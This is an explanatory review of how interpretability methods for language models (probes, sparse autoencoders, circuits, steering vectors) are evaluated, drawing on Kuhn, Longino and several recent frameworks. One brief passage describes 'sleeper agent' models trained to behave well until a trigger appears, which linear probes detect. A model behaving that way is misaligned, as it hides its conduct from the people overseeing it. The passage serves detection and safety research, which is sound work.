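# How researchers evaluate and adopt new interpretability methods for AI systems

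## Interpretability methods and what it means to accept one

An interpretability method is a procedure that takes a trained AI model and returns a claim about what the model represents or computes internally. For example, the claim might be that a language model keeps track of whether a text is positive or negative, or that nine particular components together complete a certain kind of sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives practical reasons for wanting such claims, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a system will act in untested situations. Anyone who relies on a claim has to judge the method that produced it, usually without an independent way to find the right answer.

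### From input to output

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the current numbers and adds it to them. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, one layer amounts, slightly simplified, to:

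new h = h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))

Here h is the list of numbers that enters the layer. A is the attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and M is a small network that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer while processing an input.

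No engineer chose what these numbers stand for. Developers design a training procedure, which adjusts the model's weights (the fixed numbers inside A and M) until its predictions improve. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers can read every weight exactly, repeat any run perfectly and alter any number midway, which no biologist can do with a cell. Yet researchers see only a long series of multiplications and additions, with no indication of what the arithmetic accomplishes. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect, although they had been able to read every number.

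Reading an activation one number at a time does not help much, because a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more patterns than it has numbers to store them in, so the patterns overlap. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as unproven for large language models. Researchers look for features rather than interpreting neurons one at a time. A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or a property of the input. The pattern is often a direction v, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. The dot product v·h measures how strongly that direction is present in the activation h.

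### The main kinds of method

A saliency map estimates, usually from gradients, how much a model's output for one input would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. The resulting claim is that certain parts of the input mattered most. It doesn't describe the model's steps between input and output.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labeled property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, researchers claim that the property can be read from that layer.

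Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a large collection of activations but no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a few entries of a large dictionary D. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z records how active each entry is. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second keeps most values in z at zero. The claim is that the dictionary entries are features of the model. A person or another language model then names each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most.

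Circuit discovery begins with a behaviour and a set of prompts that bring it out. Researchers switch off model components, or replace their activations with those from a different prompt, and keep the components that affect the behaviour. They then claim that this subset, the circuit, carries out the behaviour.

To make a steering vector, researchers typically take two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract the average activation for the gloomy prompts from the average for the cheerful ones. They then add a multiple of this vector to the model's activations in a later run. If the output becomes more cheerful, they claim that the vector's direction influences that behaviour.

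The last group of methods turns activations into text. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Newer tools insert the activation into a language model, sometimes one trained for this, which answers questions in ordinary language about what the activation contains.

### What a sentiment probe with 90% accuracy leaves open

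Suppose a researcher collects several thousand film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", runs each through a language model and saves the activation h from a middle layer. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is near 1 for positive reviews and near 0 for negative ones. The resulting classifier, called a probe, labels 90% of new reviews correctly. This accuracy is realistic, since *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reports about 90% in the middle layers of three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, and up to 96% with better ways of combining the activations of different tokens.

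The 90% is how often the probe's labels match human labels. The language model may not use what the probe found when it judges reviews. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the model, on saved activations, so the probe's success does not depend on what the model goes on to do with them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a direct test. The researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data in which a given linguistic property made no difference to the answer. Probes still recovered the property, sometimes with about 80% accuracy.

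To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers can remove it from the model's activations. They replace an activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1, then run the rest of the model and check whether its answers get worse. Since almost any damage to the activations might make the answers worse, they also remove random directions for comparison. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing an axis that ran from negative to positive emotion made three language models worse at classifying sentiment, while removing random directions of the same size lowered performance by at most 0.88 percentage points.

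The effect of removing a direction from a model varies widely. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) removed a single sentiment direction, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on sentences from film reviews. At that rate, a model that scored 90% where guessing scores 50% would fall to about 60%. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They built a probe from eight emotion directions in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it classified tweets with 90.70% accuracy. Yet removing those directions lowered the model's score by only 1.10 points more than removing random ones. The researchers had scaled the removal to match the random one in size, so full removal might have lowered the score further. Even finding no effect would not have proved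 that the model ignores the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

The 90% figure is also weak evidence about other kinds of text. Di Palma and colleagues tested their positive-or-negative probes only on film reviews, and they list the absence of financial, medical and social media text as a limitation. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that positive and negative texts tend to differ in topic, wording and audience as well as in sentiment, and a probe can pick up any of these differences. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes that separated true statements from false ones. They failed on changes as simple as negation, which suggests that they had detected something that merely accompanied truth in the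 training data. Sentiment directions need not fail in this way. Tigges and colleagues tried 27 examples of negation in a small model, and with most of their techniques the reading on the negated word changed sign in about nine in ten cases or more.

Simpler methods might also score 90%. If nine reviews in ten are positive, a rule that always answers "positive" does just as well, and a count of words like "wonderful" and "dull" might come close. The probe may also have learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and found that the difference was small for popular probes.

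How much better a probe looks depends a good deal on the method it is compared with. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model for the sentiment of a sentence, it was right 72% of the time on one standard dataset, against 94.5% for a probe on its activations. For the largest model the gap was smaller, at 93.4% against 96.1%, and DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for this one task, reached 96.0%. Results for probes that detect harmful requests are similarly mixed. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), these probes clearly beat a method that used only the words of the prompt when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of that lead on an independent set. On that set, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

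### Judging an explanation and judging a method

The statement "This direction carries sentiment, and the model uses it" explains one model. Experiments on that model can support or refute it, regardless of which procedure first suggested it. "Probes find the information that models use" is a claim about a method, so evaluating it requires results from many models and properties, including failures.

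The removal experiment by Tigges and colleagues is good evidence for their explanation. They had also derived the direction with five different techniques, which gave similar answers, so the result depends little on any one technique. For the same reason, it gives little assurance that a single probe would work on an unfamiliar model. Barez and colleagues complain that papers often present carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results. A reader of such papers can find several sound explanations without learning how often the method fails.

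Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from the stronger explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. A word-counting rule that agreed with the model on every review but reached its outputs through different steps would have only behavioural faithfulness.

### Pursuing, using and accepting

Philosophers of science distinguish several attitudes a community can take towards a theory, and eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Scientific Method* defines three. A community pursues a theory it considers worth developing, uses one it considers an adequate tool for some practical job, and accepts one it considers the best available description of its object. Physicists pursue string theory without accepting it. Engineers use classical physics to design bridges, although physicists no longer accept it.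 Acceptance does not require certainty, and a community can later withdraw it.

The distinction also applies to interpretability methods. Pursuing a method means spending time improving it, and a promising early result may be enough to justify that. Using a method requires evidence that it does a particular job. Accepting a method means taking its output as true, in the sense of the best available account of what happens inside the model, and basing further conclusions on it.

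A shop can use the sentiment probe to sort its customers' reviews if the probe labels those reviews correctly and costs a reasonable amount. The shop doesn't need to know whether the language model itself relies on the direction. A researcher who writes that the model uses this direction to judge reviews has accepted the probe's output as an account of the model, and needs the removal experiments as well as tests on other text.

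Barez and colleagues describe an AI safety case in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes then detected the triggered cases with a score above 99%, where chance is 50%. This makes the probes useful as an alarm, even though they don't explain how the trigger works.

Researchers can use a method for years without accepting it. Two incompatible accounts of the same model can both be useful and worth pursuing, but a researcher cannot consistently accept both. If nobody has accepted a method, that may be because nobody has tested it yet, rather than because researchers have rejected it.

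Those tests have a sensible order. The judge first settles the criteria (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness and objectivity) and looks at how scientists came to trust earlier instruments such as the telescope. The judge then checks whether the method itself produced the finding, which running it on a network with random weights can reveal. Next, the judge tries the method on cases with a known answer, checks whether repeated runs and different researchers agree, and tests how far the results generalize. The judge then compares the method with simpler ones. Finally, the judge decides what the method may be used for, after weighing the criteria against each other if they conflict.

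## The criteria: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness and objectivity

Experiments sometimes leave scientists with two theories that fit the results about equally well, and philosophers of science have tried to work out what else should count in choosing between them. The best-known list of criteria comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Critics had read his *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as reducing the choice to mob psychology. He replied in a 1973 lecture, *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, where he named five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He considered all five standard and did not claim the list was complete. Interpretability researchers have since adapted his list to explanations of neural networks.

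### Kuhn's five criteria

A theory is accurate if its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. For an interpretability method, the relevant observations are facts about the model, including how its answers change when researchers alter its activations. A probe's agreement with human labels is only weak evidence about these facts.

To be consistent, a theory must not contradict itself and should agree with accepted theories about related matters. The second requirement counted against Copernicus's theory that the earth and planets circle the sun, because the physics of his time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and why clouds drift slowly. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a comparable clash in interpretability, between two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team's explanation appeared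 valid, but the two mechanisms were incompatible, so at least one explanation must be partly wrong.

A theory has broad scope if its consequences reach far beyond the observations it was built to explain. Similarly, a method has broad scope if it works on many kinds of input, model and task. Researchers who have tried a probe only on film reviews have very little evidence that its scope is broad.

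Simplicity, in Kuhn's account, means bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unrelated. It is hard to apply because which theory is simpler can depend on what it is used for. Calculating planetary positions took as much work with the Copernican system as with Ptolemy's older system, which had the earth at the centre. But to explain only the broad pattern of the planets' motion, such as why they sometimes appear to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two.

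A fruitful theory leads researchers to new phenomena or to unnoticed relationships among known ones. Interpretability researchers often look for practical uses as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this pragmatic utility, and they mention attempts to use SAE features to build more robust classifiers and to make a model forget selected knowledge.

### Shared values and different choices

Kuhn thought that accuracy came closest to settling a choice between theories, because scientists are especially unwilling to give up prediction and explanation. But it did not settle every case. The Copernican system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. Supporters of the rival phlogiston theory, which held that burning releases a substance,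 had barely attempted this, but their theory could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and Kuhn held that they could reasonably disagree.

Kuhn concluded that the criteria work as values that influence a scientist's choice, not as rules that determine it. Two scientists may both care about simplicity but mean different things by it, or agree on its meaning but give it different weight against accuracy. To explain a particular scientist's choice, Kuhn looked at their earlier experience, philosophical views and personality.

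Some choices are still better than others. McMullin shows in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science* that Kuhn regarded accuracy, scope and fruitfulness as permanent attributes of science, provided they are loosely defined. Their exact meaning and weight change over time, but more slowly than theories do. If standards changed as fast as theories, scientists would have no fixed basis for comparing an old theory with a new one.

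Researchers may still disagree about an interpretability method after they have all accepted the same experimental results. One may prefer a circuit of two hundred components that reproduces a model's behaviour almost exactly, while another prefers a circuit of ten that reproduces most of it. They will argue more productively if each states the criterion behind their preference.

### Objectivity

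A result is objective to the extent that it does not depend on who obtained it, on arbitrary settings or on what the researcher hoped to find. Kuhn names objectivity in the title of his lecture but does not include it among his five criteria.

In *Objectivity* (2007), the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison traced the ideal of objectivity through scientific atlases, the books of pictures from which botanists, anatomists and others learned what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers aimed at what Daston and Galison call truth-to-nature. They drew an ideal plant or skeleton and left out the flaws of the specimen in front of them. From the mid-nineteenth century, many scientists came to see such corrections as a danger. They adopted mechanical objectivity, which meant restraining their own will and letting a camera or another automatic procedure make the picture, blemishes included.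 In the twentieth century, scientists added trained judgement, because a mechanical image such as an X-ray is of little use without an expert to interpret it.

Daston and Galison open with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops, which he glimpsed by a brief flash of light. His published drawings showed symmetrical splashes. When he photographed the splashes in the 1890s, they looked irregular, and he realised that he had been treating irregular splashes as accidents and choosing the perfect ones. A researcher who looks through thousands of SAE features and publishes the twenty clearest risks the same mistake. Automation removes only part of the risk. A language model can name every feature without a person choosing among them, but someone still decides how large the dictionary is and how strongly to penalise active entries.

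The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities rather than procedures. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), she argues that data support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, which people who share them rarely notice. Criticism from people with other points of view can expose these assumptions, but only if the community has public venues for criticism and changes its beliefs in response. The community also needs public standards that critics can appeal to, and intellectual authority must be equal enough that a consensus does not come from power or from excluding dissenters.

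### Longino's rival list

Longino also questions the five criteria themselves. She collected a different list from feminist writing about science, with six items:

- empirical adequacy, which is close to Kuhn's accuracy
- novelty, or a departure from accepted theories
- ontological heterogeneity, which means giving equal standing to different kinds of entity
- mutuality of interaction, where things influence each other and no single factor is in control
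- applicability to human needs
- diffusion of power, which favours research that does not demand rare expertise or expensive equipment

Several of these oppose items on Kuhn's list. Novelty opposes agreement with accepted theories, which Longino argues helps only if those theories are true. Heterogeneity opposes one form of simplicity, the preference for few kinds of entity. Her example is the economic model that treats the head of a household as its only actor and assumes that everyone else in the home has the same interests. This simple model hides the differences between members of the household. Treating its simplicity as a sign of truth assumes that the world is simple, and Longino asks what supports that assumption.

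Longino concludes that neither her list nor Kuhn's is neutral in all circumstances, and that scientists must defend a criterion for the context in which they use it. The contrast between simplicity and heterogeneity also arises in interpretability. A standard SAE describes everything in an activation as a sum of directions, which is one kind of entity. If a model also stores information in other forms, this simple description will conceal them. Diffusion of power is relevant too, since few outsiders can check the results of a method that requires a frontier model's weights and a large computing budget. Longino regards this criterion and applicability to human needs as more relevant to which theories scientists should work on than to which are plausible. In the terms of the previous section, they are reasons to pursue a method, not to accept it.

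### Valid explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine Kuhn's criteria with three other traditions in the philosophy of science. They call the result the Explanatory Virtues Framework. It is meant for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for the causal steps inside a model, and it separates two questions. The first is whether something qualifies as an explanation of this kind at all. A valid explanation must meet four conditions:

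- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding system, such as the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. Ice cream sales may predict shark attacks, but no such chain leads from one to the other.
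- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

A sentiment probe on its own does not meet the third condition, because it gives no chain of steps.

The second question is how good a valid explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi show why this needs separate criteria, using an example they call the straightforward explanation. It is a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. The record is valid, perfectly accurate and internally consistent, but useless for understanding the network because it is just as complicated and predicts nothing new.

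### The formulas

To compare explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define each virtue mathematically. In their notation, E is the explanation, x_T is the data available when researchers devised it, and x_I is data that became available later. P(x | E) is the probability of the data x given E.

**Accuracy** = P(x_T | E)

An explanation is accurate if it gives high probability to what researchers observed. The joint probability of a thousand observations is tiny even under an excellent explanation, so researchers work with its logarithm and compare explanations on the same data.

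**Co-explanation** = log [ P(x_T | E) / ( P(x_1 | E) × P(x_2 | E) × … ) ]

Here x_1, x_2 and so on are the individual observations in x_T. The formula compares the joint probability of the observations with the probability they would have if they were unrelated. Suppose researchers make two observations about a model, and an explanation gives each one a probability of 0.5. If the explanation treated them as unrelated, it would give the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but it gives the pair 0.4. Co-explanation, using natural logarithms, is then ln(0.4/0.25) = ln 1.6, or about 0.47. This means that once the first observation has occurred, the explanation raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.8. A score of zero would mean that the explanation does not connect the observations, as when someone simply combines two separate explanations.

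High co-explanation is not enough to make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite research on conspiracy theories, which often link scattered facts to a hidden cause very well. They do badly on simplicity, because they need extra assumptions to deal with contrary evidence and to explain why nobody has exposed the plot.

**Fruitfulness** = P(x_I | E)

Fruitfulness has the same form as accuracy, but it uses new data. The difference is like that between a machine learning model's score on training data and its score on a held-out test set. An example from physics is general relativity, which predicted how much the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured it in 1919. The formula doesn't account for how surprising such a prediction is. An explanation scores just as well for predicting something everyone already expected, so a fair comparison also needs the probability that rival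 explanations assigned to the same result. Kuhn's idea of fruitfulness was also broader, since it included pointing scientists towards phenomena they had not thought to look for.

**Conciseness** = |E|_B

Conciseness is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down for someone who already knows the background theory B, and lower is better. The framework has two other measures of simplicity: parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, and complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure matters for SAEs. A standard SAE aims for few active dictionary entries, which is a form of parsimony. If ten entries are active, naming each one takes about 10 bits with a dictionary of a thousand entries, but about 20 bits with a dictionary of a million. The two descriptions are equally parsimonious, but the first is more concise,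 so it is preferable unless the larger dictionary gains enough accuracy to make up for the extra bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing sparsity with description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size and prevented unwanted splitting of one feature into several.

Short descriptions do not always help people understand. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original file.

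**Hard-to-varyness** = log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

Here k is a measure of complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if it sits at a local maximum of this quantity, so that no small edit improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who compares two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth makes the testable but false prediction that winter arrives everywhere at once. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess, or grief with anger, and keep the same predictions. The modern explanation is the tilt of the earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change the predictions. To capture this difference, the formula has to class an explanation as easy to vary even when an edit only ties with the original, because swapping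 one goddess for another barely changes accuracy or complexity.

Suppose an explanation has a complexity of 100 bits and a base-2 log accuracy of −50, so its score under the formula is −150. Adding a clause to handle some exceptions adds 12 bits of complexity and raises the log accuracy to −45. The score falls to −157, so the clause was not worth adding. If the clause had raised the log accuracy to −30, the score would have risen to −142, and the original explanation would have been too easy to improve.

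Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. Their formulas define these virtues precisely but are hard to apply. For example, the claim "this direction carries sentiment" assigns no probabilities until someone specifies how strongly the direction should affect the output and how much variation to expect. To rate actual methods, Ayonrinde and Jaburi used a verbal rubric with three grades.

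### How four methods rate

The ratings concern how far a method takes each virtue into account when it produces or selects explanations. A high mark therefore does not mean that any particular explanation is right. Clustering, the simplest of the four methods, sorts a model's inputs or activations into groups and treats each input as a typical member of its group. Compact proofs, a way of evaluating explanations that other methods supply, turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance. Three rows of the ratings show the main contrasts:

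| Virtue | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | Poor | Moderate | Good | Good |
| Falsifiable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Appeals to general laws | Poor | Poor | Poor | Moderate |

Clustering lets researchers control how simple an explanation is by changing the number of groups, and they can test how well the groups predict the model's behaviour. But clustering fails as a mechanistic explanation because it gives no causal steps.

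SAEs and clustering receive a moderate mark for being hard to vary, while compact proofs receive a good one. SAEs lose marks because some features help reconstruct the activation but have little effect on what the model does next, so researchers could change those features without contradicting anything they observe in the output. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary whenever the fit is poor. SAEs do have some co-explanatory power, because one dictionary has to account for every activation from a given layer.

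Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit discovery as good on consistency, moderate on simplicity and poor on fruitfulness. The poor rating is surprising because they also write that circuit research emphasises success at predicting the effects of interventions. Their rubric reserves the lowest grade for methods that check only current data, with no held-out test. A circuit study that tested its predictions on new prompts would deserve a higher grade.

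Their most general criticism is that researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. If two circuits share components, an explanation gets no extra credit under the usual methods for showing this, and researchers have few general laws for predicting which circuits a network will contain. They compare this to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how beetles evolved. One partial exception is the induction head, an attention component that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. There is evidence that models reuse induction heads for many tasks, so the same component helps to explain several behaviours.

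### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shorter set of standards. It argues that researchers should use interpretability to evaluate models alongside benchmark scores, which measure what a model does without explaining why. To serve this purpose, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, according to the paper. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted test could prove wrong. A reproducible method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs, and its interpretation survives small changes and unfamiliar inputs. A predictive claim specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

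Their main example is a hypothetical translation model that turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor". Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might detect doctors or men, and both readings fit every training example equally well. The model is inferring gender from profession only if the neuron detects doctors. To tell which reading is right, researchers need cases where the two make different predictions, such as a doctor whom the text identifies as a woman.

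Lee and colleagues rate four families of method:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model learns to predict concepts that experts have labeled, such as features of a knee X-ray, and bases its answer on them. Experts can test the explanation by correcting a wrong concept and seeing whether the answer improves. But the concepts rarely transfer to other tasks. Attention explanations show which words a model draws on most as it processes a text. Critics have long complained that these explanations build intuition but make no claim that a test could refute.

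The case against SAEs is the most detailed. Adding an SAE feature to a model's activations can have the intended effect on one input and fail on a similar one. The features also depend on the SAE's training text. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, a feature for refusing requests emerged from chat-formatted text but failed to generalise when the researchers switched to ordinary web text.

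Ayonrinde and Jaburi give SAEs a good mark for falsifiability, whereas Lee and colleagues give them only a "maybe". The two groups define falsifiability differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to yield testable predictions, which SAE explanations do. Lee and colleagues also expect a stable causal unit, predictable effects when researchers intervene on it, and clear conditions for success or failure. Without those conditions, a researcher whose intervention fails can always say that the feature meant something slightly different.

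Their "yes" for the reproducibility of probing seems too generous. Repeated training may well produce similar probes, but their definition of reproducibility also requires an interpretation to hold on unfamiliar inputs. The probes for true statements described in the previous section failed on sentences containing a negation.

### Five tiers of evidence

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade a method by the strength of the evidence behind it. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers:

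1. The underlying AI system performs well, the interpretation reflects how the system works, and the result is useful to a particular group for a particular task.
2. Independent experts can check the output rigorously and in a reasonable amount of time.
3. The output stays stable under small changes, and different groups of people understand it in the same way.
4. The method works on many datasets, ideally dozens, including artificial ones with known answers.
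5. The method suggests new experiments or interventions, and these succeed.

The first four tiers overlap with accuracy, objectivity, consistency and scope. The fifth is a demanding form of fruitfulness because someone must act on the method's output and find out whether it was right.

Their fullest example is the iterative random forest, a statistical method rather than a tool for language models. A random forest makes predictions by combining the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the data. The iterative version builds the forest repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the variables that mattered most in the previous round. If two variables often appear on the same path through a tree, the method counts them as a possible interaction. It then repeats the analysis on resampled data and keeps only the interactions that appear consistently.

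One team used a version of this method to look for genes that affect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The team trained the forest to predict the mass of the heart's left ventricle from genetic data with more than a billion possible interactions. Heart specialists then reviewed the proposed genes and gene pairs without knowing how the method had ranked them. As negative controls, the list also included interactions from the middle of the ranking and interactions chosen at random. If the specialists had found the controls just as convincing, their approval of the top candidates would have meant little, because biologists can invent a plausible story for many pairs of genes. In laboratory experiments, the team confirmed four of the five findings it tested.

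The blind review would be the easiest part for interpretability researchers to copy. A person judging whether SAE features have clear meanings could also judge random directions, without knowing which are which.

The laboratory result is good evidence, but it rests on only five tests. Four successes in five give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99% for the true success rate. Sanchez and Yu also place a study of fruit fly embryos in the fifth tier, because 80% of its top 20 pairwise interactions matched experiments in the literature. This agreement with earlier findings is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

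The fifth tier also tests something different from faithfulness. The heart experiments showed that certain genes interact in living cells, and they would have shown this even if the method had described the forest's calculations incorrectly. If a model had learned something false about the heart, a perfectly faithful interpretation of it would fail the fifth tier. Someone who wants to know whether a language model is deceiving its users needs a correct description of the model, even if the model is wrong about the world.

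Sanchez and Yu rate the iterative random forest "robust" on the first, third and fifth tiers and "partial" on the other two. They also rate three newer methods. One finds circuits in language models and highlights the words they attend to. They rate it "partial" on the first four tiers and "unaddressed" on the fifth. Another finds combinations of words that jointly affect a model's answer. It has no evidence for the third or fifth tier and is rated "partial" on the others. The last turns a model of brain activity into a hypothesis about which ideas activate a brain region, then tests it by scanning people as they take in stories written for the purpose. They rate it "robust" on the fifth tier and "partial" on the rest, although its experiments succeeded less often than those on heart disease.

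Yu helped develop all four methods. The framework grew out of work on the iterative random forest, so it is not surprising that this method gets the best grades. Judging by both Longino's conditions and the framework's own second tier, the grades would be more credible if people with no stake in the methods had assigned them.

### Do the criteria lead to truth?

All these lists face the objection that researchers may prefer simple, unified and fruitful explanations because they find them satisfying, whether or not they are true. Kuhn himself had written in an earlier book that the appeal of Copernican astronomy was at first aesthetic. If the criteria only reflect researchers' tastes, the fact that a method meets all of them shows nothing about the model.

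The philosopher John Norton criticizes Kuhn for not explaining why these criteria should lead to truth. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* (2021), Norton objects to calling them "values", because people usually hold values for their own sake and are free to choose them. A criterion for finding the truth is a means to an end, and whether it works depends on the world, so choosing to value astrology can't make it reliable. Kuhn wrote that he could not explain why science succeeds, and that doing so would amount to solving the problem of induction, which is how to justify reasoning from past cases to future ones. Norton replies that Kuhn could have defended the criteria one at a time without solving that problem. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, similarly finds only a minimal kind of objectivity in Kuhn's account, because Kuhn does not ground his values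 in anything that would make them guides to truth.

Two of the criteria, consistency and accuracy, are easy to defend. If an explanation contradicts itself, part of it must be false. If it disagrees with careful observations, there is a mistake in the explanation or in the assumptions that connect it to those observations.

McMullin defends the others. He treats predictive accuracy and explanatory power as the goals of science, and criteria such as unity and fruitfulness as means to them. Scientists can check a means by looking at its track record or by analysing why it ought to work. He also disputes that the appeal of the Copernican system was a matter of taste, arguing that the harmony astronomers experienced was partly a better explanation. Mercury and Venus always stay near the sun in the sky. Ptolemy had to build this in as a separate assumption, but for Copernicus it followed from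 both planets circling the sun.

Norton's answer is more limited. He argues that a virtue such as simplicity stands in for background facts about the subject, so preferring the simpler hypothesis works only when those facts support it. This is a useful warning for interpretability, because little is known about which kinds of simplicity trained networks share. For example, a person would do clock arithmetic by adding the numbers and subtracting the size of the clock when the total is too large, but the small network that learned the task used waves. Anyone who had picked the explanation that was simpler for a person would have been wrong about the network.

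*Evaluating Explanations* defines an explanatory virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, and it cites philosophical work for the argument that the virtues it lists meet this definition. That argument draws on sciences such as physics and astronomy, so it does not settle whether the same properties indicate truth in explanations of neural networks. To help answer that question, researchers can build networks whose mechanisms they already know, collect competing explanations of them, and check whether the simpler or more unified ones are correct more often.

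Until such results accumulate, accuracy under intervention and success on new predictions deserve the most weight, because the model's response can show that an explanation is wrong, however attractive it is. Simplicity and unity are reasonable grounds for deciding which explanation to test first. McMullin's appeal to a track record will become stronger with time, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi date mechanistic interpretability only to 2020, while the telescope and the microscope have had four centuries to build their records.

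## How scientists came to trust the telescope, the microscope and the thermometer

When Galileo announced in March 1610 that four moons circled Jupiter, nobody could check the claim without a telescope. Early users of microscopes and thermometers had the same problem, because nothing else could show or measure what their instruments did. Scientists came to trust all three instruments, but at different speeds. Astronomers generally accepted Jupiter's moons within nine months, whereas a leading anatomist still banned the microscope from his laboratory in 1800, about two centuries after its invention.

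### Galileo's telescope

Galileo, who taught mathematics at Padua, built his own telescopes after hearing of the Dutch invention in 1609. Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* uses his log to trace what he saw with them. On 7 January 1610 he saw three bright stars in a line beside Jupiter and took them for ordinary stars. The following night all three were west of the planet. Galileo assumed that Jupiter had moved past them, although his tables had it moving the other way. On 10 January he could see only two, now to the east. By 11 January he had concluded that they were wandering bodies and not fixed stars, and on 13 January he found a fourth. He went on to record more than sixty arrangements over 44 almost consecutive nights. These records take up about 40% of *Sidereus nuncius* (*The Starry Messenger*), the book announcing the discovery.

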